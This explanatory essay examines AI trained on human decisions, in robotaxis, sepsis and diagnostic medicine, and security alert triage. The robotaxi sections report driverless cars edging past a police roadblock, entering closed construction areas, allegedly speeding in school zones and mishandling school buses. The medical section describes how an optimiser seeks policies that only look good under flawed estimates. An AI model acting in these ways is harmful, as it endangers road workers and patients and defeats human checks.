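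The newest complaint concerns Tesla's robotaxis, which have no human driver. According to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the agency opened a review in October 2026 of a petition alleging that the cars speed near schools. The petition covers about 1,000 vehicles and links to three videos. The agency knew of no crashes and had not decided whether to open a full investigation. Many people speed near schools, so the robotaxis could have learned to do so from human drivers. But Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) also reports a Belgian safety group's finding that Tesla's supervised system often misreads speed limits. Misread signs could also explain the alleged speeding, and the cars' behavior would look the same in either case.

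### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator, has the strongest evidence that a car can be safer than people on real roads. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports that the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance.

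To estimate how often people would have crashed, Waymo's researchers use police crash records and mileage estimates for the cities where its cars operate. They adjust the human rate for the parts of each city where the cars drive most, since a busy centre is more dangerous than a quiet suburb. They count every injury crash involving a Waymo car, even if another driver caused it, for example by hitting the car from behind at a red light.

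The human rate also needs a correction because people don't report every crash to the police. NHTSA estimates that about a third of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo raises the human rate accordingly. This correction favors Waymo, but without it the 100 human crashes become about 68, and Waymo's 18 is still 74 percent fewer.

Crash rates are hard to compare unless the cars were driven on similar roads. Tesla also advertises that FSD compares favourably with human drivers, with one serious collision per 5.3 million miles. According to Sina, critics object that drivers use FSD mostly on easy roads such as motorways, while the human figures include city streets, night driving and bad weather. Tesla's figure also depends on the people supervising the cars, who may prevent crashes by taking over, whereas Waymo's driverless cars have nobody at the wheel.

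Waymo chose the benchmark, the adjustments and the outcomes it highlights. Federal rules require it to report crashes, so outsiders can check its crash counts more easily than the fairness of the human comparison. The comparison group includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, many of them in older cars with fewer safety features. A large advantage over this group doesn't show that Waymo's cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver in a new car.

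Even 270 million miles is a small sample for measuring deaths. About one person dies on American roads for every 80 million miles driven, which would mean three or four deaths over that distance. If Waymo's cars had been involved in one or two, chance alone could explain the difference. Injury crashes are common enough for a firmer comparison, but they reveal little about rare disasters.

### Situations people would have understood

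Some dangerous behaviour never appears in crash statistics. On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back traffic on a motorway near San Francisco while a crew cleared debris. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes how a driverless Waymo approached the front row of traffic and edged towards a gap near the patrol cars. Several officers moved their cars to block it, and one swerved into the gap. The Waymo then stopped trying to pass and stayed in its lane.

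In a traffic break, police may stop traffic or lead it slowly along the motorway while a patrol car weaves across the lanes. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused on first encountering one, but slowing down and staying behind the police, and believes any other driver would have done the same. The Waymo might have avoided hitting anyone, but officers and road workers rely on drivers staying behind the patrol cars. A car that gets past them may reach people who think the road is closed.

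A human-likeness constraint seems useful here, since hardly any driver would try to overtake a police roadblock, but it helps only if the base policy correctly predicts what people would do. Traffic breaks are rare, so an imitator may have few recordings of them to learn from. Hogan had never seen one before but handled it correctly by working out what the officers were probably doing. Training a car to match people's actions in ordinary traffic doesn't guarantee that it will learn to make that inference.

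Waymo's cars had also entered a closed construction area. On 11 November California barred them from its motorways, citing the traffic break and their behaviour around closed lanes. Waymo paused driverless motorway rides nationwide a week later. According to Fortune, the company said no collisions or injuries had resulted from the incidents. Its crash rate would therefore have been the same if its cars had obeyed the police and kept out of the closed area.

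On 20 November Waymo issued a recall over closed motorway lanes and junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. Hogan reports that the company was handling it with a software update. At such a junction, a police officer may wave cars through a red light. Most drivers understand that the officer's signal overrides the light, but a car trained to stop at every red light may stay stopped.

Simply teaching the car to follow hand signals could create another danger. Hogan asks what the car should do if the person waving isn't a police officer, or if the officer directs it onto a motorway where it isn't allowed to drive. People judge these situations from uniforms, gestures and what other drivers are doing, though they occasionally get it wrong. Recordings of car movements capture only part of the information people use.

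Some lapses by Waymo cars happen in ordinary situations. Claims Journal reports that two US agencies have opened investigations into the cars' failures to slow or stop properly for school buses. The rules for school buses are written down, and a designer could train directly against violations, as Tesla did for stop signs. Traffic breaks and hand signals are harder to train for because a designer would have to anticipate many variations.

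### A model driver as the minimum

Designers can test whether an AI drives more safely than people instead of training it to imitate them. A *human reference model* predicts how a competent, attentive driver would respond to a situation. Engineers put the model and the AI through the same situation and compare the results. A KL penalty discourages an AI from braking sooner than people do, but in this kind of test, earlier braking counts in the AI's favour if it prevents a crash.

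Waymo's established model for estimating when a person would react to a threat is NIEON, short for "Non-Impaired driver with Eyes ON the conflict". It is based on the idea that drivers constantly predict what others will do and act to avoid surprises. Suppose a car waiting at a side road starts to pull out. An approaching driver expects it to wait, and at first the movement could mean almost nothing. As the car keeps coming, it contradicts that expectation, and at some point the driver reacts.

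NIEON models a driver who is never drunk, asleep or looking at a phone, and who therefore performs better than the typical driver. This driver still takes time to react, as any person does. The benchmark is therefore a higher standard for a robotaxi than the average of all drivers, but it doesn't require the robotaxi to prevent crashes that nobody could.

Waymo's researchers simulated reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, replacing the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake with either Waymo's system or the NIEON model. Waymo reported in 2022 that its system cut the risk of serious injury by 93 percent and the model cut it by 84 percent. Waymo's system therefore left less than half as much risk as the model, 7 percent of the original compared with 16 percent.

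Replacing the original driver with the model of an attentive one removed most of the risk, so a car could be far safer than the drivers in these crashes and still be worse than a careful person. The study is better evidence than the 82 percent figure on whether Waymo's system outperforms attentive people, but it covers only a particular kind of crash and takes place in simulation. A system might also do better than the model on average and still hit someone whom an attentive driver would have avoided.

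In June 2026 Waymo introduced a more complete model called ReD, for "Reference Driver", which it developed with researchers at Delft University of Technology. NIEON concentrates on when a person reacts, while ReD also models what the person does next. It works in a loop:

1. The model starts with beliefs about the situation, including what other road users might do. It might expect the car at the side road to wait but allow some chance that it will pull out.
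2. It compares these beliefs with what happens. If the other car creeps forward, the model becomes more surprised and gives more weight to the possibility that it will pull out.
3. It compares possible responses, taking account of its remaining uncertainty, and chooses to brake, swerve or do both.
4. It keeps observing and revising. If the other car stops, the model can abandon its emergency manoeuvre.

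ReD can also act before an emergency begins. A competent driver might slow down on seeing the car at the side road, well before it moves, and so avoid braking hard. A benchmark that models only last-second reactions leaves this out, so a robotaxi could score well for quick reactions in a situation that a careful driver would never have got into.

ReD runs without hand-coded rules or human annotations, so engineers could apply it to thousands of scenarios. However, Waymo built both the robotaxi and the benchmark model, and if the model reacts a little too slowly, the robotaxi will look better than it should. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use and is working with regulators and standards organisations, which gives outsiders a chance to test the model against real drivers.

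Even an accurate model of collision avoidance covers only part of driving. A rolling stop at an empty junction involves no conflict, so a test based on conflicts would not detect it. Better braking would not have made the Waymo on the motorway stay behind the patrol cars. Someone also has to decide how careful the model should be. Researchers can measure how quickly attentive people brake, but how much a driver should slow down near a blind corner is partly a judgement about acceptable risk.

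### The careful and competent driver in law

The law has long held drivers to a higher standard than typical driving. In Britain, driving is careless if it falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. A driver can't defend a charge merely by showing that most drivers do the same thing.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 applies a similar standard to machines. It requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and at making British roads safer than they would be without such vehicles. The Act separately requires a self-driving vehicle to be able to travel legally, with an acceptably low risk of committing traffic offences.

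A standard based on typical driving would excuse a rolling stop wherever most drivers make one, and might even fault a car for stopping. Under the British Act, however, a car that routinely ignored stop signs would have trouble meeting the legality requirement, even if it never hit anyone. Tesla's request in Europe to let its cars exceed the speed limit to match surrounding traffic would face a similar difficulty under the Act.

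UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, defines part of its standard in numbers. It requires these systems to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. When a slower car cuts in ahead, the system must avoid hitting it if the time to collision is greater than

closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 seconds

The first part is the time to collision needed to brake at 6 metres per second squared, and the second allows for a delay. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the threshold is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of 12 metres. At 20 metres per second, it is about 2 seconds, or 40 metres. The other car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, so the rule doesn't require an impossible reaction to a car that suddenly appears.

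The regulation's guidance also includes a model of an attentive driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Many real drivers would take longer because they were looking elsewhere, but a collision that the attentive driver would have avoided is still preventable under this standard.

Such formulas work because a cut-in involves a few measurable quantities, such as distance and closing speed. The British standard is less precise but applies more broadly. A careful and competent driver would recognise a police roadblock and stay behind it, although no calculation of stopping distance could show that this was right.

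## Clinical decisions learned from clinicians

Hospital records usually show both what a doctor decided and what happened to the patient afterwards, so a designer can train a model to predict either one. A model trained to predict decisions imitates doctors, so it will fail to flag the same patients they overlook. Training it to predict outcomes instead allows its predictions to differ from doctors' judgments, and in some of those cases the doctors will be wrong.

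### Predicting the doctor or the patient

Emergency doctors often have to decide whether to test someone for a recent heart attack. *Human and Machine Intelligence in Medicine* (2021), a talk by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan, explains why this is difficult. Chest pain, nausea and trouble breathing have many causes, and the easy tests are inconclusive. A stress test or a catheterisation, in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the heart's arteries, gives a clearer result but costs much more. Yet missing a heart attack is dangerous, because 10 to 20 percent are fatal and treatment roughly halves deaths and complications.

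In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Mullainathan and the physician Ziad Obermeyer trained an algorithm on patients who had been through these tests to predict from their records whether a test would find a problem. They then compared its predictions with doctors' choices about whom to test. They found that doctors tested many patients who were predictably at low risk and left many at high risk untested. Money alone can't easily explain this, because a hospital that earns a fee for each test has a reason to test too many people, but not to skip the ones most likely to need it.

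Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors use too simple a model of risk and give too much weight to symptoms that seem typical of a heart attack, such as chest pain. A model trained on the same records to imitate doctors would learn that chest pain strongly predicts testing, and would recommend few tests for high-risk patients without chest pain. If most doctors skip the test for these patients, restricting the model to human-typical actions would make this error hard to correct.

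Mullainathan and Obermeyer were also on a team that studied knee X-rays. Radiologists grade the severity of arthritis on a standard scale, and the grades influence who gets a knee replacement. Black patients tend to report more pain than white patients with the same grade, which could mean that the extra pain comes from something outside the knee, such as stress. The team trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain rather than the radiologists' grade. The network's predictions accounted for 43 percent of the racial gap in pain, compared with 9 percent for the standard grades.

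Much of the extra pain therefore seems to come from features of the knee that the scale misses. A network trained to reproduce the grades would have learned to miss those features too. The results were similar for patients with lower incomes or less education. The network performed this well partly because it was trained on a diverse group of patients. But predicting pain doesn't show that surgery would relieve it, so the network's score alone isn't enough to decide who should have an operation.

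Outcomes in training data can also reflect human decisions. In 2019 Obermeyer, Mullainathan and two colleagues examined an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help. It predicted an outcome, future medical costs, but hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much help Black patients needed. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those offered help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

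In *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer (2023) raises the same question about heart attacks, asking which variable an algorithm is predicting when it predicts one. It could be a protein in the blood, a pattern on an electrocardiogram or a blocked artery, and the choice would change which patients the algorithm flags.

### Patients nobody tested

A model that predicts whether doctors will test a patient has complete data, because every patient was either tested or not, but a model that predicts test results has data only for the patients doctors chose to test.

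Suppose 1,000 patients have records that look the same. Doctors test 100 of them and find blocked arteries in 20. A model trained on the tested patients will predict a 20 percent risk for all 1,000. But perhaps the doctors picked those 100 because they looked grey and sweaty, which nobody wrote down. The number of patients with blocked arteries could be anything from 20, if all the untested patients are healthy, to 920, if they all have blockages.

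Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at what later happened to untested patients. Many whom the algorithm had rated high-risk soon had serious heart problems or died, so the doctors hadn't simply seen signs that these patients were fine. This check is useful but incomplete, because some people with a blocked artery recover without a diagnosis, and others die of something that a heart test wouldn't have prevented.

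They also compared emergency-room shifts that test more patients with shifts that test fewer. Patients don't choose who is on duty when they fall ill, so those who arrive on different shifts should be similar on average, including in ways the records leave out. If high-risk patients do better when they arrive on a shift that tests more, the extra tests are probably the reason. The comparison confirmed that doctors both over-tested and under-tested.

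Even this natural experiment can only measure the value of testing for patients whom some shifts would test and others wouldn't. Comparing shifts can't show what a test would find in the kinds of patients that no shift tests, so the evidence is weakest for the habits that doctors share most widely.

### Learning how to treat sepsis

Choosing a treatment is harder to learn from records than choosing a test, because doctors make many decisions in a row and each can change the patient's condition. Researchers have studied this most closely in sepsis, in which the body damages its own organs as it responds to an infection. Sepsis kills more than 270,000 people a year in the United States.

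In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues introduced the AI Clinician, which learned from about 17,000 admissions to intensive care in Boston. It sorted patients' conditions into 750 types and, every four hours, chose one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure. It received a reward if the patient survived and a penalty if they died. On average it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. In records from other hospitals, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations.

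Critics objected to this result because the patients whose doses matched may have differed from the others in ways that affected survival. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), Omer Gottesman and colleagues advised researchers to ask whether the AI had access to all the information doctors had acted on, and how many patients' records were relevant to the new policy.

Doctors usually treat septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, with norepinephrine first. They can add a second drug, vasopressin, but guidelines give little direction on when. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a system on data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. Its reward combined survival with blood pressure, organ function, norepinephrine dose and lactate,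 a chemical that builds up in the blood during shock.

The researchers then applied the learned rule to the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. The last four rows give the median at the time of starting vasopressin:

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
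| Organ failure score (0 to 24, higher is worse) | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The main difference is that doctors tended to keep vasopressin for patients who were already very ill, while the rule gave it to nearly everyone, and at an earlier stage of illness.

Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated that the rule would have earned a higher reward than the doctors did. They also checked, hour by hour, whether each doctor's action matched the rule. After adjusting for recorded differences between patients, the odds of death were 19 percent lower when the actions matched, and the odds of needing dialysis were 53 percent lower. The odds of needing a ventilator were unchanged.

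The finding of lower mortality depended on some of the researchers' choices. It was no longer statistically significant when they divided time into two-hour blocks or weighted all parts of the reward equally. When they had the system give less weight to distant rewards, the reduction in the odds of death shrank to 9 percent, which chance could explain.

An unrecorded difference between patients could also explain the result. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an *E-value* of 1.46, which means that a hidden factor could account for the whole association if it made both death and a departure from the rule about 1.46 times as likely. By the same formula, a hidden factor that made both about 1.27 times as likely would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. The records didn't include the source of the infection or how quickly doctors dealt with it, and either could plausibly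 have an effect that large. Doctors who start vasopressin early may also watch their patients more closely.

The researchers ran two checks that should have found no association if the method was sound. In one, they tested whether following the rule predicted death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours. Neither found a significant association, which is somewhat reassuring but can't rule out every hidden factor.

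Other evidence on early vasopressin is mixed. In another study of past records, described in ICU Management & Practice (2025), starting within six hours was associated with 31 percent lower odds of death. But The Bottom Line's appraisal, *OVISS*, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in deaths. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* concludes from a later analysis of records that outcomes depend more on how severe the shock is than on any fixed time limit. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical-care doctor Natalie Achamallah said OVISS doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

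A randomised trial could answer that question. Randomly assigning patients to the rule or to usual care would tend to even out hidden differences between the groups. The trial would also show how often doctors follow the rule's advice and whether the extra vasopressin causes harm. About 41 percent of the patients in the outside hospitals died. If the rule cut that to 36 percent, roughly what the OVISS result implies, a trial would need about 3,000 patients to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

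### Why unusual treatments are hard to judge from records

To estimate from past records how well a new policy would work, researchers look for patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy recommends. They then give those patients extra weight, to stand in for everyone else. In *importance sampling*, a patient's weight is

the product, over all decisions, of AI(a) / human(a)

where a is the action the doctor took. If the policy always recommends a treatment that doctors choose a fifth of the time, each matching patient counts five times, and patients who got a different treatment count for nothing.

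The number of matching patients falls quickly as the policy moves away from usual practice, and falls faster still when there are many decisions. Starting with 10,000 patients, the expected number whose treatment matches the policy throughout is:

| Chance that doctors make the policy's choice each time | 1 decision | 5 decisions | 10 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9,000 | 5,905 | 3,487 |
| 80% | 8,000 | 3,277 | 1,074 |
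| 50% | 5,000 | 313 | 10 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 3 | fewer than 1 |

If 40 percent of patients die, 1,074 matches are enough to estimate the policy's mortality to within about 3 percentage points. With 10 matches the margin is about 30 points, so even a large decrease or increase in mortality could go undetected.

For policies that sometimes choose one action and sometimes another, a useful approximation is that N records are worth about

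N / (1 + χ²)

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the policy from doctors' behaviour over the whole course of treatment. This is the same measure that Laidlaw and colleagues use as a penalty. It was about 980 for correcting the rolling stop, so 10,000 recorded approaches to that stop sign would be worth about 10. A quantilizer's cap keeps the loss within bounds. With q = 0.1, no weight can exceed 10, so 10,000 records are worth at least 1,000, provided that the cap applies to the whole course of treatment.

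OVISS is a more moderate case. If giving vasopressin at any point counts as a single choice, the chi-squared divergence between the doctors' rate of 31 percent and the rule's 87 percent is about 1.5, which gives the 10,217 records an effective sample size of about 4,100. Matches are much rarer when timing also counts. Among the 2,362 patients who got vasopressin from their doctors and would have under the rule, only 14 percent got it in the hour the rule recommended.

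The weights can also be unstable. A patient whose doctors made several unusual choices in a row may count as much as hundreds of others, so one death can greatly change the estimate. Kalimouttou and colleagues used a version of the method that divides by the total weight, which prevents impossible answers such as a mortality above 100 percent. But if one patient has nearly all the weight, the estimate still depends almost entirely on that patient's outcome. In the smallest OVISS test group, 628 patients in California, the estimated advantage in reward was 15 points, with a range of uncertainty from −48 to 129.

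More records reduce these problems, but they don't remove the effects of doctors' unrecorded reasons. Suppose 30 percent of patients have a warning sign that doctors notice but nobody records. Of these patients, 60 percent die, compared with 30 percent of the rest. Suppose also that doctors give a drug that has no effect to 2 percent of patients, and that 95 percent of those treated lack the warning sign. Then 31.5 percent of treated patients will die, compared with 39 percent of all patients. The drug will seem to prevent about one death in five, and more records will make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

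Now suppose doctors give the same useless drug to 98 percent of patients. Mortality among the treated patients will be within half a point of 39 percent, whichever 2 percent the doctors leave out. Doctors' hidden reasons for a choice can distort its apparent results far more when the choice is rare than when it is nearly universal.

The best argument for keeping a medical AI close to what clinicians do is that researchers can estimate from records how many patients will die under a policy near usual practice. A policy far from usual practice may look excellent because a few patients were lucky or the records omit a warning sign, and a system trained to maximise its estimated reward will tend to find such policies.

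However, the argument only concerns what can be learned from records, and a treatment isn't worse because few doctors have tried it. If doctors share a bad habit, their records will always contain too few patients who were treated differently, and a rule of staying close to practice would preserve the habit indefinitely. A trial can supply the missing patients by assigning half of its participants to each treatment at random. Every weight is then 2, however rare the treatment used to be, and doctors' hidden reasons no longer affect who gets it. The argument is therefore a good reason for hospitals to keep untested deviations out of routine care, but not out of trials.

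Doctors also differ from one another more than an average suggests. In the OVISS records, they gave vasopressin to 47 percent of patients at a Boston hospital, 24 percent in a Pennsylvania hospital system and 20 percent in a sample of hospitals across the country. A policy that looks unusual in one hospital may be close to normal practice in another, so records from several hospitals can support a fairly large change in any one of them. (Patients at those hospitals may differ too, so the comparison still needs care.)

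### Microsoft's simulated patients

Simulation can also test unusual decisions without risking patients. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and choose the next question or test. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, MAI-DxO was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for general physicians with reference materials, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

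In the simulation from *SDBench* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues), the AI or physician starts with a short case summary that doesn't reveal the diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case report and provides answers and test results on request. Another model then rates the final diagnosis against the true one from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct. Because the score depends on the true diagnosis, there is no penalty for investigating in a way that doctors wouldn't, apart from the cost of the tests.

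Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the 21 physicians in an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), had no access to textbooks. Those physicians scored 20 percent. The 2026 study partly answers this objection. Physicians scored 22 percent without references and 36 percent with textbooks and internet searches, according to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. References helped, but they closed less than a quarter of the gap. The report also notes the criticism that hospitals normally send cases this hard to specialists or teams, whom the study didn't test.

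The simulation also has a missing-outcome problem. If a player orders a test that the real doctors never ordered, the case report contains no result, so the gatekeeper invents a realistic one. An AI that investigates in unusual ways will get more invented results than one that behaves like the original doctors. An invented result might point to the diagnosis more or less clearly than a real one would, and there is no way to tell which from the final score.

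The case reports also leave out much of a doctor's work, because someone has already questioned the patient, decided which details matter and written them down. The physician Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, expects AI to learn to build an accurate picture from a messy real case, but these tests hardly measure that skill. The simulation counts only the price of a diagnostic test, though a real biopsy can also injure the patient. And a correct diagnosis helps patients only if it leads to better treatment.

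Published cases are also an unusual mix of patients, because all of the journal's cases have a diagnosis worth finding, whereas many people who come to a hospital have nothing serious. The University of Washington's *Mammography experts caution against assuming AI’s benefit* describes how such a mix can mislead. A test set of 240 breast scans might include 100 with cancer, while ordinary screening finds about 5 cancers in every 1,000 scans. If a program flags 90 percent of cancers and 10 percent of healthy scans, 87 percent of the scans it flags in the test set will have cancer, compared with only about 4 percent in ordinary screening.

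Older mammography software won US approval after doing well in studies of this kind. Later research overturned those results, but in 2016 more than 92 percent of US imaging facilities still used the software. Microsoft has begun a study of MAI-DxO with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which should show how much of its advantage remains outside the simulation.

### When doctors can overrule the AI

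In most hospitals a doctor makes the final decision, whatever the AI recommends. This also restricts the AI to human-typical actions, because doctors are most likely to reject advice that differs from what they would have done. They may catch the AI's errors this way, but they may also reject advice that would have corrected their own mistakes.

Some experiments suggest that doctors discard good advice. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors who could consult GPT-4 on difficult written cases scored 76 percent, doctors without it scored 74 percent, and GPT-4 by itself scored 92 percent. However, some of the doctors who could consult GPT-4 may have prompted it poorly rather than rejected its advice.

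Later trials found larger benefits. Goh and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4 raised doctors' scores on questions about managing patients' care by 6.5 percentage points, to about the level of GPT-4 alone. In another 2025 trial, Selin Everett and colleagues had 70 clinicians and an AI diagnose each case independently, then gave the clinicians a summary of their disagreements with the AI. Clinicians scored 85 percent if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 percent if they gave their own first, compared with 75 percent using ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90 percent, but the trial was too small to show that it was really better than the clinicians who worked with it.

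Doctors also fail to catch errors. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors with training in AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice for three cases. These doctors scored 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for those who got correct advice. Real systems are rarely wrong half the time, and doctors might become more suspicious of one that was, so the trial is better evidence that doctors can miss errors than of how often they do.

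PRAIM, a 2025 study of about 460,000 women screened for breast cancer in Germany, compared radiologists who chose to use an AI system with those who didn't. Radiologists using it found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, while the others found 5.7. The study wasn't randomised, but it recorded disagreements between radiologists and the AI in both directions. In about 4,000 cases, a radiologist judged a scan normal, the AI rated it highly suspicious, and the software prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists changed their minds in about 1,100 of these cases, and 204 of those women had cancer.

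Radiologists also further examined about 8,000 scans that the AI had marked as normal, and found 20 cancers. The AI's warnings therefore led to about ten times as many cancer diagnoses as these further examinations did. But nobody knows how many cancers were among the roughly 2,900 scans for which radiologists rejected the AI's warning, because most of those women had no further tests at the time.

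Following patients for longer can fill in some of these missing outcomes. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which an AI chose the scans that needed a second reader. The AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists made the decisions. Radiologists in the AI group found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent less reading. The final results, published in 2026, counted cancers found between screening rounds, after a clear scan. The AI group had 1.55 of these per 1,000 women, and the other group had 1.76. The difference could be due to chance, but the results make it unlikely that the AI was causing radiologists to miss many more dangerous cancers.

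A 2025 study by Robert Korom and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, covered almost 40,000 visits to primary-care clinics in Nairobi. Software based on a language model reviewed clinicians' notes as they worked and warned them of possible mistakes, but they were free to ignore the warnings. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the software made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. The share of patients who reported recovering didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

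## Security operations learned from analysts

Large organisations employ security analysts to protect their computer networks. Monitoring software raises an alert when it detects something suspicious, and the analysts triage the alerts, closing those that look harmless and escalating the rest for a closer look. Defenders also decide whether to isolate a machine, which stops an intruder from using it to reach others but prevents its owner from working. They grant or refuse access to files and systems, and decide when to install patches, which repair flaws in software but might break something else.

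Designers can train an AI on records of any of these decisions. As in medicine, a model that learns from decisions instead of outcomes will repeat people's mistakes. But mistakes in security can be harder to discover. A patient often comes back sicker after a doctor misses a heart attack, while an intruder nobody noticed may never appear in the records.

### More alerts than people can read

Analysts work in a security operations centre, which usually has three tiers, according to *SAIBERSOC* (2020). First-tier analysts look at incoming alerts, and any alert they close may get no further review.

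Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, studied a nine-person centre at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications. Between 2018 and 2022, its network monitor raised 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and only about 0.01 percent were connected to a successful attack. At least 27 percent came from failed attacks. Another 49 percent correctly detected activity that turned out to be legitimate.

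Analysts need 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one serious alert, according to *SherAgent* (2026). Most alerts warrant less time, but even at ten seconds each, 24,000 alerts would take 67 hours, which is nearly a full working day for each of the nine people.

More recent figures also show heavy workloads. In *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a single educational institution accounted for more than 28 million alerts at another centre. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Ghifiardi and Rachman, 2026) used 74,909 alerts from a 90-day period, all with analysts' verdicts, which is more than 800 verdicts a day.

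### How closed alerts become "harmless" ones

The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes training on analysts' past decisions as a common way to build software that filters alerts. *CORTEX* (2025) describes one such system, AACT, which imitates analysts to close harmless alerts automatically. In the training data, an alert that an analyst investigated for an hour has the same "harmless" label as one that an analyst closed along with two hundred others at the end of a shift.

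Analysts' labels can depend more on their employer than on the threat. Liu and Wang (2026), in *HESP*, examined Microsoft's GUIDE dataset, in which analysts at more than 5,000 organisations graded about 700,000 incidents. Knowing which organisation graded an incident removes about two thirds of the uncertainty about its grade. An organisation's previous grades for the same kind of alert predicted its new grade 91 percent of the time. Organisations face different threats, so some of this variation may be justified. But several large ones gave every incident the same grade, which probably reflects a policy or a habit. Microsoft built a triage product on grades like these. Its paper, *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024), acknowledges some bias because analysts don't grade every type of incident.

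Analysts may also agree with the software that raised the alert. In Ghifiardi and Rachman's data, if analysts judged one alert a threat and another harmless, ranking the two by the category the software had assigned put the threat first 99.5 percent of the time. (This is hard to reconcile with the paper's regression, which used the category along with six other features and reached only 80 percent.) Either the software is very good or analysts rarely question it, and we can't tell which from their verdicts. If engineers also use past verdicts to update the categories, they will reinforce any mistake that the analysts and the software share.

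Some intrusions never get a label because they never raise an alert. When a detection rule produces too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion, which makes the rule ignore a particular circumstance. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) found that over nine years, maintainers of SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules, added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 87 percent of exclusions were still in force after three years. Most probably made sense when maintainers added them. At the supercomputing centre, Yang and colleagues found that network alerts couldn't have detected 4 of the 11 successful attacks they examined, so a model trained on those alerts could learn nothing about those four.

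### An illustrative example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a centre's records contain 100 malware warnings and 1,000 alerts about logins at odd hours, and that 50 of each come from real attacks. Analysts check the malware warnings one by one and recognise 45 of the attacks. They close most of the login alerts in bulk and recognise only 5. They never mistake a harmless alert for an attack.

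A model learns from these labels how risky each type of alert is and escalates any type with a risk of at least 2 percent. It can't tell alerts of the same type apart.

| Illustrative figures | Malware warnings | Odd-hour logins |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 100 | 1,000 |
| Alerts from real attacks | 50 | 50 |
| Attacks that analysts recognise | 45 | 5 |
| True risk | 50% | 5% |
| Risk the model learns | 45% | 0.5% |
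| Attacks the model escalates | 50 | 0 |

The model corrects the analysts' occasional error of missing a malware attack, but it repeats their habitual error of missing login attacks, and does so every time. It escalates 50 of the 100 attacks, the same number the analysts recognised. But a test against the analysts' labels would show it catching 45 of 50 attacks, or 90 percent. With correct labels, the model would escalate both types and catch all 100 attacks, although analysts would then have 1,100 alerts to investigate instead of 100.

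The next round of training could be worse. If the model closes login alerts automatically, analysts will stop seeing them, and the new records won't contain even the five attacks they used to recognise.

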